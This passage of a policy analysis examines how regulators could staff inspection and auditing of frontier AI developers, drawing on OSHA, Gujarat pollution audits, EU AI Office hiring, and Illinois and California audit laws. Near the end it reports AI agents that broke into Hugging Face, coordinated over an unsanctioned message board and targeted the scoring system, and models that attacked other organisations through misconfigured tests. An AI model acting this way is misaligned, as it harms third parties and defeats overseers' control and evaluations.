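The agency does far better with the specialists, even though no inspector visits eight of the ten companies that year. This argument fails when inspections become too rare, because the specialists' skill is wasted if they come only once in 500 years. OSHA passed the point where the argument holds long before 2005.

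Targeting directs inspections to where they matter most only if the regulator's information predicts the harm it wants to prevent. Past injuries predict future injuries fairly well. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) found that a randomly assigned federal OSHA inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9 per cent reduction. It estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many by using machine learning to choose the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most injuries. Choosing the workplaces with the highest predicted injuries would have worked nearly as well. But the same approach would have steered inspectors away from Texas City, because its injury rate was low.

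False information can also make a good ranking unreliable. The chemical security programme ranked facilities partly by how far a toxic release could spread, a distance the facilities calculated themselves. When GAO checked one reported distance with the same calculator, the correct figure was nearly three times as large. A regulator that relies on a ranking should therefore choose some visits at random, so that firms can't avoid inspection by reporting good numbers and so that it can find what the ranking has missed.

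There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an agency might be able to visit all of them, but it would still have to choose what to examine at each. Counting users' complaints about a chatbot would repeat the mistake of relying on injury rates, because a model that is polite to millions of customers may still help one of them make a weapon. An inspector with two days at a developer could ask the engineers to rerun one dangerous-capability test with better tools and more time, which could reveal that the company had underestimated what its model can do. Spending those days confirming that every employee had completed a safety course could not reveal this.

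## How much inspection capacity would frontier AI need, and how much exists?

Under fairly simple assumptions, a government would need about 160 specialists to run its own tests on every major frontier model for four kinds of danger. The EU unit that oversees the most capable models has about 40 people. They could read and question what developers send them, but could repeat only a small share of the developers' tests.

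### Which part of capacity is scarcest?

Inspection capacity depends on staff, skill, access and speed. Before 2005, OSHA was mainly short of staff for the thousands of plants it oversaw. An agency for frontier AI might oversee only six companies. A large government can easily employ enough people for that, but it would have more trouble finding people with the right skills. For example, an inspector has to judge whether a company's virology test drew out everything the model could do, and few people outside the companies have run such a test.

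The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the federal body that tests frontier models. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, similarly thinks its main limits would be the cost of scarce experts, whom the companies also want to hire, and the cost of secure computers for classified work. Ordinary computing power matters less, because testing a finished model takes far less of it than training one.

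Frequent releases make the shortage of skilled inspectors worse. An AI inspection that takes a year may cover a model the company has already replaced, whereas a refinery inspector who returns after a year will find the same distillation tower. Hiring more people helps only if they already know how to test models, because there is little time to train them between releases.

Legislators can give inspectors access, as the EU did in August 2026, much faster than they can supply skill. In California, access is scarcer than skill, because even an excellent inspector can't judge internal test results that SB 53 gives her no right to see.

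### Comparing AI with nine other industries

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examined how governments organise audits in nine areas, including aviation, medical devices, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Public bodies did more of the auditing themselves, and employed more people for it, where the risks were serious and a few companies dominated the market.

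To estimate how many auditing staff AI would need, they divided the number of auditing staff at each industry's regulator by the industry's revenue. They then multiplied by $25 billion, their figure for the American generative AI industry's revenue in 2024. The table shows five of the American cases.

| What the regulator oversees | Auditing staff | Staff for an industry of $25 billion | Technical share |
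|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | 40–60% |
| Aircraft safety | 1,800 | 600–900 | 70–90% |
| Cybersecurity of the power grid | Under 30 | 250–400 | 70–90% |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | 70–90% |
| Credit ratings of securities | 30 | Under 30 | 0–20% |

Stein and colleagues conclude that a public body in a jurisdiction like the United States will need hundreds of auditing staff if the risks of advanced AI are serious and the market stays concentrated.

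The appendices in *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), a longer version of the paper, show how rough the numbers are. The nuclear regulator doesn't publish a count of its cybersecurity auditors, so the researchers assumed that one unit's 108 staff split their time equally among its duties, which gave 36 auditors. They then divided by the estimated American market for nuclear cybersecurity, about $0.36 billion, rather than the much larger revenue of the power stations. This choice largely explains why the nuclear row is the highest in the table. Dividing 36 by 0.36 gives 100 staff per billion dollars, but the appendix reports 67.

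The researchers call their estimates "initial, rough approximations" and acknowledge that demand for audits does not necessarily track the size of the AI industry. They also did not measure whether the nine regimes work, which matters because a regulator's current staffing may be far too low. For example, anyone using OSHA's process safety team as a model in 2004 would have concluded that a handful of inspectors was normal.

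The AI industry has since grown far beyond $25 billion. If its revenue were ten times that, the aviation ratio would imply 6,000 to 9,000 auditors, even if the same six companies released the same number of models. The number of models is a better starting point than revenue, because a model doesn't take ten times as long to test when ten times as many people pay to use it.

### An estimate based on releases

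The estimate below uses two figures from Stein and colleagues and three assumptions.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | 6 | Stein and colleagues' assumption about the market |
| Major releases per developer per year | 4 | Assumed |
| Auditors per release, for one risk domain | 12 | Stein and colleagues suggest up to a dozen per threat |
| Weeks each audit takes | 6 | Assumed |
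| Working weeks per person per year | 44 | Assumed |

Multiplying the first four figures gives 1,728 person-weeks a year for one risk domain. If each person works 44 weeks a year, that takes about 39 people. According to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian report that draws on Politico, the European Commission has singled out four serious dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, mass manipulation, and chemical, biological or nuclear attacks. Covering all four would take about 157 people.

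The least certain input is probably team size. Stein and colleagues asked specialists how many people it would take to test one model. For several kinds of testing, including expert red-teaming, respondents estimated 10 to 100 people for a month if AI came to look highly dangerous within one to three years. Only 11 specialists replied, three of them from AI companies. Changing only the number of auditors gives the following totals.

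| Auditors per release and domain | Staff for one domain | Staff for four domains |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33 | 131 |
| 12 | 39 | 157 |
| 30 | 98 | 393 |
| 100 | 327 | 1,309 |

An agency could hardly find 1,309 people with the right skills at any salary. The lower rows are more useful for planning. They leave out managers, lawyers, security audits, and models that a company uses only in-house, all of which would add to the staff needed. But teams can reuse much of their work from one model to the next, and some releases will be small updates that don't need a full audit, which would reduce it.

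The calculation also assumes that companies spread their releases evenly over the year. Each release occupies 48 auditors across the four domains for six weeks, so a staff of 157 can handle two or three releases at once. If five companies released models in the same six weeks, perhaps in response to one another, the agency would need 240 auditors. It would have to send smaller teams, skip some domains or make companies wait.

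An agency needs far fewer people if it judges the company's evidence instead of collecting its own. Stein and colleagues' specialists estimated that judging all the test evidence on one model would take 3 to 20 people one month. For 24 releases a year, that comes to 7 to 44 full-time staff. But someone who only reads the results may not notice that the company tested its model with poor tools or too little time.

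### What the EU has

Commission executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. She said most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Press counts of the unit in the summer of 2026 were slightly lower, at 36 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*) and 37 (tportal).

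A second unit deals with regulation and compliance. The two units together employ 71 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The rest of the AI Office does other work, such as promoting AI research and innovation, so its total headcount is a poor measure of its capacity to inspect.

That total has also grown less than expected, taking two years to reach roughly the size planned for the office's opening. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) reported the Commission's announcement in May 2024 that the office would have more than 140 staff when it opened that June. The following year it had just over 125. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reported that a Commission official put the figure at about 145 in August 2026.

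Suppose the safety unit had 36 people who worked only on overseeing the six developers in the estimate. If ten of them spent four weeks judging the evidence on each release, that work would occupy about 22 of the staff. The other 14 could carry out eight full tests a year. Testing every release in every domain would require 96, so the unit could repeat about one test in twelve. This might be enough to make companies careful if they couldn't predict which tests the unit would choose. In practice the unit would manage less, because some of its staff are managers or policy specialists and because the safety chapter of the Code of Practice may apply to as many as fifteen companies.

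The European Commission expects to offer about 40 contract posts in the AI Office's two enforcement units during 2027, subject to a budget that was not yet settled, according to *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). The posts are open to technology specialists, lawyers, operations specialists and paralegals, so only some of the new staff would be able to test a model. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported just before enforcement began that the office was adding 38 people, possibly to fill the same posts.

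Even if the Commission fills all 40, the two units will have about 111 people. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has said they need at least 200. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that Pour Demain, a policy organisation, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models. The AI researcher Théophile Touzet told Dagens PS that overseeing the most powerful models would probably take more than 150. The worked estimate of 157 is close to these figures, but its inputs are too uncertain to confirm them.

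The office can call on outside help, including a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic has offered the agency access to its Mythos model. Panel members presumably have other jobs, so they are better suited to advising on difficult cases than to spending six weeks on every release.

With so few staff, the Commission also has to choose which risks to prioritize. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, warned in Dagens PS that it should not spend all its effort on cyberattacks and loss of control just because those risks were in the headlines. That concern is reasonable for an office that enforces the whole AI Act, but assigning part of the safety unit to other harms would leave even fewer people to check for catastrophic ones.

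### Bodies that rely on agreements

Britain's AI Security Institute had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. It started with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the EU AI Office. But Britain had no equivalent of the AI Act, so the institute depends on developers voluntarily letting it test their models. A developer can limit what it shares or withdraw without breaking a law.

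The British institute had roughly twice as many technical staff as the EU's whole safety unit, but the EU has the power to demand access. The two could help each other, and Virkkunen has called for closer cooperation between national AI safety bodies, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). British testers could share their methods fairly easily, but results that a company provided in confidence would be harder to pass on.

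American developers have also given CAISI pre-release access to models by agreement. A draft House bill implies funding of about $100 million a year for CAISI, according to Khan. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed making CAISI's evaluations compulsory for the most capable models. Under the proposal, CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release. If it missed its deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff, the company could release the model without penalty.

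Under this proposal, a shortage of inspectors would directly weaken the rule. In the earlier example of five releases in six weeks, an agency with 157 auditors would miss some deadlines, and the models affected would reach the public before their evaluations were finished. Khan suggests either matching the agency's funding to the number of evaluations or giving it a limited extension when it runs late. An extension seems the better default because the company would have to wait longer to release its model, which would give it a reason to want a well-staffed evaluator.

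| Body | Size or funding | How it learns about models |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | About 145 staff, 71 of them in the two enforcement units | Can compel companies to provide documents and access to models |
| UK AI Security Institute | About 250 staff, 90 of them technical (August 2025) | Agreements with developers |
| US CAISI | A draft bill implies about $100 million a year | Agreements with developers |
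| California's Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | Existing offices with many other duties | Reports that SB 53 requires, whistleblowers and lawsuits |
| New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services | Companies' duties begin in January 2027 | Reports that the RAISE Act requires |

Under its present law, California would gain little by hiring 40 model testers. It could make better use of a few people who can read safety frameworks closely and compare them with incident reports and whistleblowers' accounts. New York's office will have similar work, and will also need people who can write sensible rules if it uses its rulemaking power.

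### Hiring against the companies

In 2025, the EU AI Office advertised salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, on which staff pay little tax. Transformer reported that technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year. András Baneth, a specialist in EU staffing, blamed rigid pay scales that leave little room for better offers.

The total cost would not be very large for a government. Employing 157 specialists would cost about $19 million a year at $120,000 each, or $157 million at $1 million each. The higher figure exceeds the entire budget implied by the American draft bill, but it is small compared with what the companies spend. Politicians may still find it hard to defend paying an inspector several times as much as the minister. Britain already pays its institute's staff more than typical civil servants.

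Pay is only part of the EU's difficulty. Commission staff must be EU citizens, and there is some political pressure to balance nationalities. Hiring takes several months, and candidates accept other jobs in the meantime. The British institute can employ people of nearly any nationality in many technical roles, and at least two people moved there from the AI Office in 2025. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, according to tportal. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, who has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience of telecoms policy but had not worked directly on AI safety.

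The new EU posts start with one-year contracts that the Commission can extend to a total of six years. A specialist may therefore leave just after learning how a particular company works. However, regular turnover lets the Commission hire people who have left developers more recently and know more about current methods. OpenAI's proposal for CAISI also includes temporary postings for researchers from outside government. It would use the hiring powers of the American programme for subsidising chip factories, though Khan argues that these would speed up recruitment without closing the pay gap.

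Recruiting inspectors from the companies creates conflicts of interest. An inspector may have helped design the test she is judging, or may hope to return to her old employer on a much higher salary. Khan thinks some movement in both directions is almost unavoidable and recommends barring inspectors from cases involving former employers and making them wait before returning to industry. These rules are sensible, but they also reduce inspection capacity. If a quarter of an agency's testers came from one company, the agency could not use them to inspect that company.

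### Can AI tools ease the work?

An inspector could use an AI system to compare a developer's safety framework with its test reports and list every promise that the reports don't mention. In its June proposal, OpenAI suggests that outside assessors could also use AI in their reviews. Both uses are plausible, but they are suggestions rather than measured results from inspections.

Johnson, Levine and Toffel's estimate of what machine learning could have done for OSHA is somewhat closer to a measurement, but they did not test a tool with inspectors. Their study was also about choosing which workplaces to visit, which is a small problem when there are only six.

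Automation has helped most with the simplest tests. Specialists in Stein and colleagues' study estimated that running automated benchmarks on a model would take one to three people one week, a small fraction of the effort they expected for red-teaming. But benchmarks are of little use for finding dangers that nobody has listed. These estimates are from 2024, and newer AI agents may be able to do some of the red-teaming.

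An agency could test whether an AI tool helps inspectors by planting known faults in a set of safety files and having two groups review them, one with the tool and one without. It should count the faults each group finds as well as the hours each spends. If the tool halves the reading time but the inspectors overlook the same faults, the agency can examine more files without being more likely to catch a bad analysis in any one of them. A tool that produces tidy summaries might even make inspectors less likely to open the original test data.

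The agency would also have to decide whose model to use. The most capable models come from the companies it inspects, and a developer might reasonably object to officials putting its confidential test results into a competitor's system. The agency could address that objection by running a model on its own secure computers, but it would then need engineers to maintain the model, and it already has trouble hiring them.

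## Can outside auditors or permanent supervisors make up for scarce inspectors?

An agency that can't hire enough inspectors could let private auditors check developers, or assign a few officials to follow each company continuously. Private audits can reduce the number of officials the agency needs, and continuous supervision can make better use of those it has. Both still require some officials who can tell a good capability test from a bad one. Private auditors may also have a financial reason not to report the faults they find.

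### When the client chooses and pays

In most private audits, the firm being audited chooses and pays the auditor, then decides whether to rehire it. An auditor may therefore lose a client by reporting a serious problem, and may attract others through a reputation for leniency. This can distort the results even without bribery, because the auditor can resolve doubtful cases in the client's favor or skip an expensive measurement that might reveal a problem.

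Competition can make this worse. If clients only want a clean report, the auditor who spends the least on investigating can offer the lowest price.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in Gujarat, where they also ran the experiment with extra inspections. Since 1996, the state had required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited the plant three times, measured pollutants in its waste water and air emissions, and sent the results to the state regulator.

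The safeguards were strict on paper. Auditors needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years. They could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose their certificate for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use and gave them little more than a formal review.

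The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities for two years. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of a proper audit and left a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges did not compete for the same audits.
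4. In the second year, the fund paid for accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched these back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits wrongly reported that pollution was within the legal limit, often just within it. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to do this. Plants responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

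Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully when the plant neither chose nor paid them. This suggests that the old system's main problem was its incentives rather than a few dishonest firms.

Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each change contributed, because they introduced the changes together. They argue that the parts depend on one another. A higher fee won't stop an auditor from also taking money from the plant if nobody repeats the readings. Back-checks do little if auditors still get work by being known as lenient. The fund's money was raised for the study, so a permanent scheme would need another source, such as a levy on the plants.

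Honest audits would probably have achieved much less if the regulator had ignored them. The regulator could have a plant's electricity cut off, so the worst polluters had good reason to fear an accurate report.

### Could a regulator back-check an AI audit?

An AI model is easier to back-check than a factory in one respect, because the developer can keep an exact copy of the model that the auditor tested, and another team can test that copy months later. A factory's emissions vary from day to day, so two honest testers can get different readings.

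The difficulty with AI audits is deciding what counts as an accurate result. Gujarat's auditors and back-checkers measured the same pollutants by the same standard procedure. AI testers have no such procedure, so two good teams may get different scores. If an agency cut the pay of every auditor who disagreed with it, auditors would learn to copy the agency's methods, including its mistakes.

One alternative is to plant a fault and see whether the auditor reports it. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman in which whoever hires the inspector does this secretly. An AI regulator could arrange for the auditor to receive a copy of a model with a deliberately hidden ability, or records with one required test missing. The few employees who prepared the material would have to keep the secret from the auditor, which might be difficult if the company wanted its auditor to look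 good.

Back-checks would save a lot of staff. In the earlier estimate, a government needed about 157 specialists to run every test itself, whereas repeating a random fifth of the tests would take about 31. But the smaller team would need the same skills, such as virology, because it would be running the same kinds of tests.

### Which audits could private firms do?

Stein and colleagues use the nine industries they studied to suggest how governments and private auditors could divide the work. They first consider how critical an audit is, which depends on how serious and uncertain the risk is, how hard it is to verify the company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. They then consider how many audits the industry needs and who has the skills to do them. For example, private bodies do most of the checking of radio devices in the United States because there are many devices and a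 faulty one does relatively little harm.

For frontier AI, this leads to the following division.

| Audit | What the auditor might ask | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Did the company follow its procedure for assessing risk? | Private auditors under public oversight |
| Security | Could someone steal the model's weights? | Mostly private auditors under public oversight |
| Standard model tests | How well does the model answer a fixed set of questions? | Private auditors under public oversight |
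| In-depth model tests for critical risks | Can experts with special tools, or a view of the model's internal workings, draw out a dangerous ability? | A public body or experts it appoints |

Stein and colleagues note that some security audits involve information that would harm the public if it leaked, so a government might want to conduct those audits itself too. They also want officials to see what private auditors learn, since auditors may not want to share it. In aviation and some other industries, regulators used this continued access to write more standard guidelines, and private auditors took over more of the work over time.

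The study did not test which division works best, but this one seems sensible, particularly because a private auditor who misses a dangerous ability may not discover the mistake until someone uses that ability. The first and last rows are hard to separate, however. A governance auditor can confirm that a company tested its model on the promised date, but needs much of the knowledge in the last row to judge whether the test was any good.

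### Illinois requires audits, and California approves auditors

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when its governor signed Senate Bill 315 in July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. The law covers the same large developers as California's SB 53. From January 2028, each must hire an auditor every year to check its compliance with the act's requirements for safety frameworks and reports.

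The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* addresses the most obvious conflicts of interest. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make any payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. Its report must explain any material departure from the law's requirements, assess the developer's internal controls, describe its methods and disclose conflicts of interest.

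The developer still chooses the auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else the next year. An auditor who writes a harsh report is paid in full but may lose the next contract. The audit provision doesn't limit how many years an auditor can serve the same company, set up auditor accreditation, or require anyone to repeat part of an audit. The act's penalties apply to developers, not to auditors who give them false approval. In several of these respects, Illinois has weaker safeguards than Gujarat had before the experiment, when nearly a third of audits contained a false pass.

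Audits may work better in Illinois because public companies and well-known audit firms have reputations to protect, and the developer must publish the report. But the published copy may omit trade secrets and sensitive security information, and the state receives the same redacted version. An official who suspects that the auditor missed something may not be able to tell from the report.

The market for these audits could also be very small. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the law requires. If an auditor has only about six possible clients, losing one would hurt it far more than losing one textile plant would have hurt an audit firm in Gujarat.

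Even an honest auditor would check only compliance with the law, so a company whose committee met for an hour and approved its safeguards could pass.

Illinois's act already makes large developers share the cost of administering it. The legislature could improve the system by using the same levy to pay auditors and fund back-checks, and by having the state assign the auditors.

On 9 September 2026, California enacted Senate Bill 813, which gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set up a system for selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations", according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). These organisations have proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also hold working groups on standards, and each approved organisation must report every year to the agency and the legislature.

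Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes the scheme as voluntary and says verifiers must be independent of the companies they assess. A companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported. These laws might help a developer find a competent auditor, but they do not require it to hire one.

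An early draft of SB 813 gave developers a strong reason to volunteer for certification. If someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. This presumption would also have made lenient certifiers more attractive to developers. The legislature later dropped it.

A developer might eventually use a verifier approved in California for its Illinois audit. The approval would help show that the auditor was competent. But Gujarat's auditors had state certificates too, so approval alone will not make an auditor report bad news about a client.

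### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

The US federal government has so far relied on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, as NDTV Profit explained in *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps...* (September 2026).

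A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor, or none, without breaking the law. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (October 2026). If Clayton's staff reviewed the auditors' work, companies would have more reason to choose good auditors, but his office would need people who understood the audits.

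The accord probably wouldn't excuse a developer from an audit in Illinois. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own rules only if the federal rules require equivalent independent audits.

Some developers have offered closer access. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). An embedded evaluator could see a test being planned, months before an annual auditor might read about it.

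The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in gives some idea of what outsiders can learn with good access. METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August 2026, on the same day OpenAI and Redwood, another AI safety research group, published their own reports. METR found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board.

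An outsider who examined only the damage to Hugging Face could hardly have discovered that the agents seemed more focused on the scoring than on the answers. The finding matters for preventing another attack, because a company that thought its agents were after the answers might only hide the answers better and leave in place a scoring system that the agents still had reason to investigate.

But this access came after the harm, and the reports appeared more than six weeks after the attack began. An evaluator already inside OpenAI might have spotted the message board while the test was running. Her ability to stop the test would have depended on the powers OpenAI had given her.

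The pledges leave that problem unsolved. Embedded evaluators have no legal right to stay if the company asks them to leave, and a company can withdraw a voluntary pledge, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. The companies would need to settle in advance what evaluators can see, whom they can warn and what they can publish. If evaluators must ask permission to publish, the public will not know whether their silence means they found nothing.

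The table compares these arrangements with the system that worked in Gujarat. Some entries are inferences, because several of the arrangements are new and voluntary.

| | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who accredits | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | The researchers, at random | A central fund | The state regulator | Engineering colleges repeat a fifth of the readings |
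| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer | The developer | Nobody, though the act sets qualifications | No routine check of the audit work |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Presumably the developer, if it wants an assessment | Presumably the developer | A state agency | The agency, under procedures it has yet to develop |
| White House accord | Presumably the company | Presumably the company | No legal requirement | No legal requirement |
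| Embedded evaluators | The company, by agreement with the evaluator | Depends on the agreement | No legal requirement | No legal requirement |

### How permanent supervision would work

Bank supervisors are about as close to a company as an embedded evaluator, but they work for the government. The largest American banks send them daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports. Supervisors spend most of their time reading these reports, and they regularly meet people at the bank, from directors to specialists. They mainly judge whether the bank has a sound process for managing risk. If an answer worries them, they examine the underlying data themselves.

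Permanent supervision takes too many people for a regulator with very few staff. In 2014, the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned exclusively to each of the eight largest banking groups. Teams of that size at six frontier developers would take 90 to 120 people. The main advantage of permanent supervision is that officials don't have to relearn how a company works at every visit.

Wills argues for supervising frontier AI in a blog post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, but the views are his own. He proposes that the law forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepts supervision. Supervisors would first receive regular reports on the developer's work, safety measures and test results, and could then ask for more information.

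Wills expects supervisors to start mostly by spreading good practice from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in an extreme case, revoke the developer's licence. They could also learn about abilities the developer had not announced and watch how it used its models internally.

If a developer plans to test several hundred agents for hacking ability on a Thursday, its permanent supervisor might read the plan the Monday before and find that nobody knows who last checked the test's isolation. She can tell the company to postpone the test until a separate team has checked it. An embedded evaluator could give the same warning, but the company could ignore it. An annual auditor might find the missing check the following spring. An inspector who visited that Monday might have no rule to cite, because nobody had written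 one about isolating hacking tests.

Supervision therefore suits a field where officials don't yet know which rules to write, but it also gives individual officials wide discretion. Wills acknowledges that they might use it arbitrarily, or hold back useful products out of excessive caution. Companies might not know in advance what a supervisor would accept. An agency could reduce these problems by making supervisors give written reasons for major decisions and letting companies appeal, although appeals would need to be fast when a release was waiting.

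### Capture and weak powers

Supervisors may also become too lenient, which is known as regulatory capture. Like inspectors, they may hope for a job at the company, but even those who don't may come to share its staff's views after spending every week with them. Confidentiality makes this harder to detect, because outsiders can't see which warnings supervisors decided not to pursue.

Wills thinks the pay gap makes this risk particularly serious, but believes agencies could still attract good people by offering real authority and the chance to serve the public. That will work for some candidates, but an agency also needs protection against those who leave.

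One common suggestion is to move supervisors to another company at least every five years. That seems too slow for frontier AI, since the first safety framework appeared only in 2023. Moving them every year or two would be safer, but the agency would lose some of the familiarity with each company that justified permanent supervision. It could instead replace only part of each team at a time.

Another remedy is to examine one issue at every company at once. For instance, after Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured tests had let its models attack other organisations, a separate team could have checked how every developer isolated such tests. Such reviews would show whether one company's supervisors had accepted an arrangement that supervisors at other companies would have rejected. They would also help officials notice dangers common to the industry. Bank supervisors were criticised for missing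 dangers of this kind before the 2008 financial crisis.

An honest and skilled supervisor can still fail if nobody acts on her warnings, as OSHA's experience at Texas City suggests. The same could happen at an AI company if a supervisor could write warnings but not delay a test or impose a penalty, because the company would soon learn that it could ignore the warnings.

Supervisors could instead have strong powers but little understanding, and might then stop harmless work while missing a dangerous experiment nearby. Their access to confidential material also makes them a target for spies, so an agency should be reluctant to let them take away a model's weights when they could examine the model at the company's offices.

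### A blueprint that combines both

In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed a federal system that uses both supervisors and private auditors. The system, described in ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would cover developers that train models with at least 10²⁶ operations and spend at least $100 million a year on training. The government would set minimum standards for their safety frameworks and revise them regularly, but no revision could lower the safety margin.

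The blueprint separates two judgements: whether a developer follows its framework ("compliance assurance") and whether the framework meets the government's standards ("adequacy assurance"). Private firms could eventually help with the first, but the government would always make the second. A company whose framework is vague could therefore fail even if it followed it.

At the start, government staff would do all the examinations. One group would test models, and another, based on the Federal Reserve's teams at the largest banks, would follow each developer's safety practices. ARI wants both because testing a model can show that it has crossed a capability threshold and the company has done nothing about it, while examining the company can show that it never ran the test.

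Private verifiers would take part only after an official certified that there were enough competent ones for a particular kind of risk. In the second phase, the government and a verifier chosen by the developer would each examine the developer. In the third, two private verifiers would do so, one chosen by the developer and one by the government. Officials would still conduct some examinations in every field, and a marked difference between two results would prompt a review.

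This proposal comes closer to the Gujarat reforms than any of the new American laws do. Developers would pay into a fund run by the regulator, which would pay the verifiers. The government would choose some verifiers, inspect their work, rotate them, and limit how much of their income could come from one developer. The main thing the proposal lacks is a reward for accuracy, although a verifier could lose its accreditation for acting in bad faith.

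Some of the old conflict of interest would remain in the third phase, because a verifier assigned by the government to examine a company's cyber risks one year might hope the company would choose it to examine biological risks the next. The income limit would only partly help in a market this small, since a verifier that earned equal amounts from six developers would still get about 17 per cent of its income from each. It would be simpler for the government to assign both verifiers, and the Gujarat results give no reason to let the client choose one.

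ARI would also keep auditors legally responsible for negligent work once the system depended on them. Developers could not use a clean report as a defence against a lawsuit. They would therefore have less reason to look for a lenient verifier than under the early draft of SB 813.

The blueprint would also let named senior officials halt the development or use of a model, or recall it, in an emergency. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. This usefully limits arbitrary decisions, but officials would have only three days to prepare a request with technical evidence strong enough to convince a judge. They would find this much easier if they had already been following the company for months.

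ARI expects officials to be competent to do the work but to need private help with its volume. That is probably too optimistic for the first few years, since the EU has struggled to find model testers despite having strong legal reasons to hire them. ARI recommends dedicated funding and special hiring powers. Without them, the opening phase, in which the government does everything, could produce a backlog like the one for chemical security plans.

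### What officials would still need to know

Each arrangement moves different work out of the agency, so the skills that remain inside it differ too.

| Arrangement | What officials must still be able to do |
|---|---|
| Audits by a firm the developer chooses | Notice what the auditor didn't examine, and recognise a weak explanation in a redacted report |
| Assigned audits with back-checks | Choose which work to repeat, rerun difficult tests, and decide who is right when testers disagree |
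| Embedded evaluators | Understand a warning well enough to act on it, if the evaluator is free to pass it on |
| Permanent supervision | Follow a company's technical work from week to week, and know when to interrupt it |
| ARI's blueprint | Run tests, supervise companies and verifiers, and write the minimum standards |

The option in the first row looks cheapest, and Illinois may be able to manage it with a few lawyers and one or two people who know how developers test models. But a small office that receives only redacted reports will depend almost entirely on the auditor's honesty. Adding assigned auditors and back-checks would require perhaps 30 more specialists if the state repeated full model tests, and far fewer if it repeated only checks of records and procedures.

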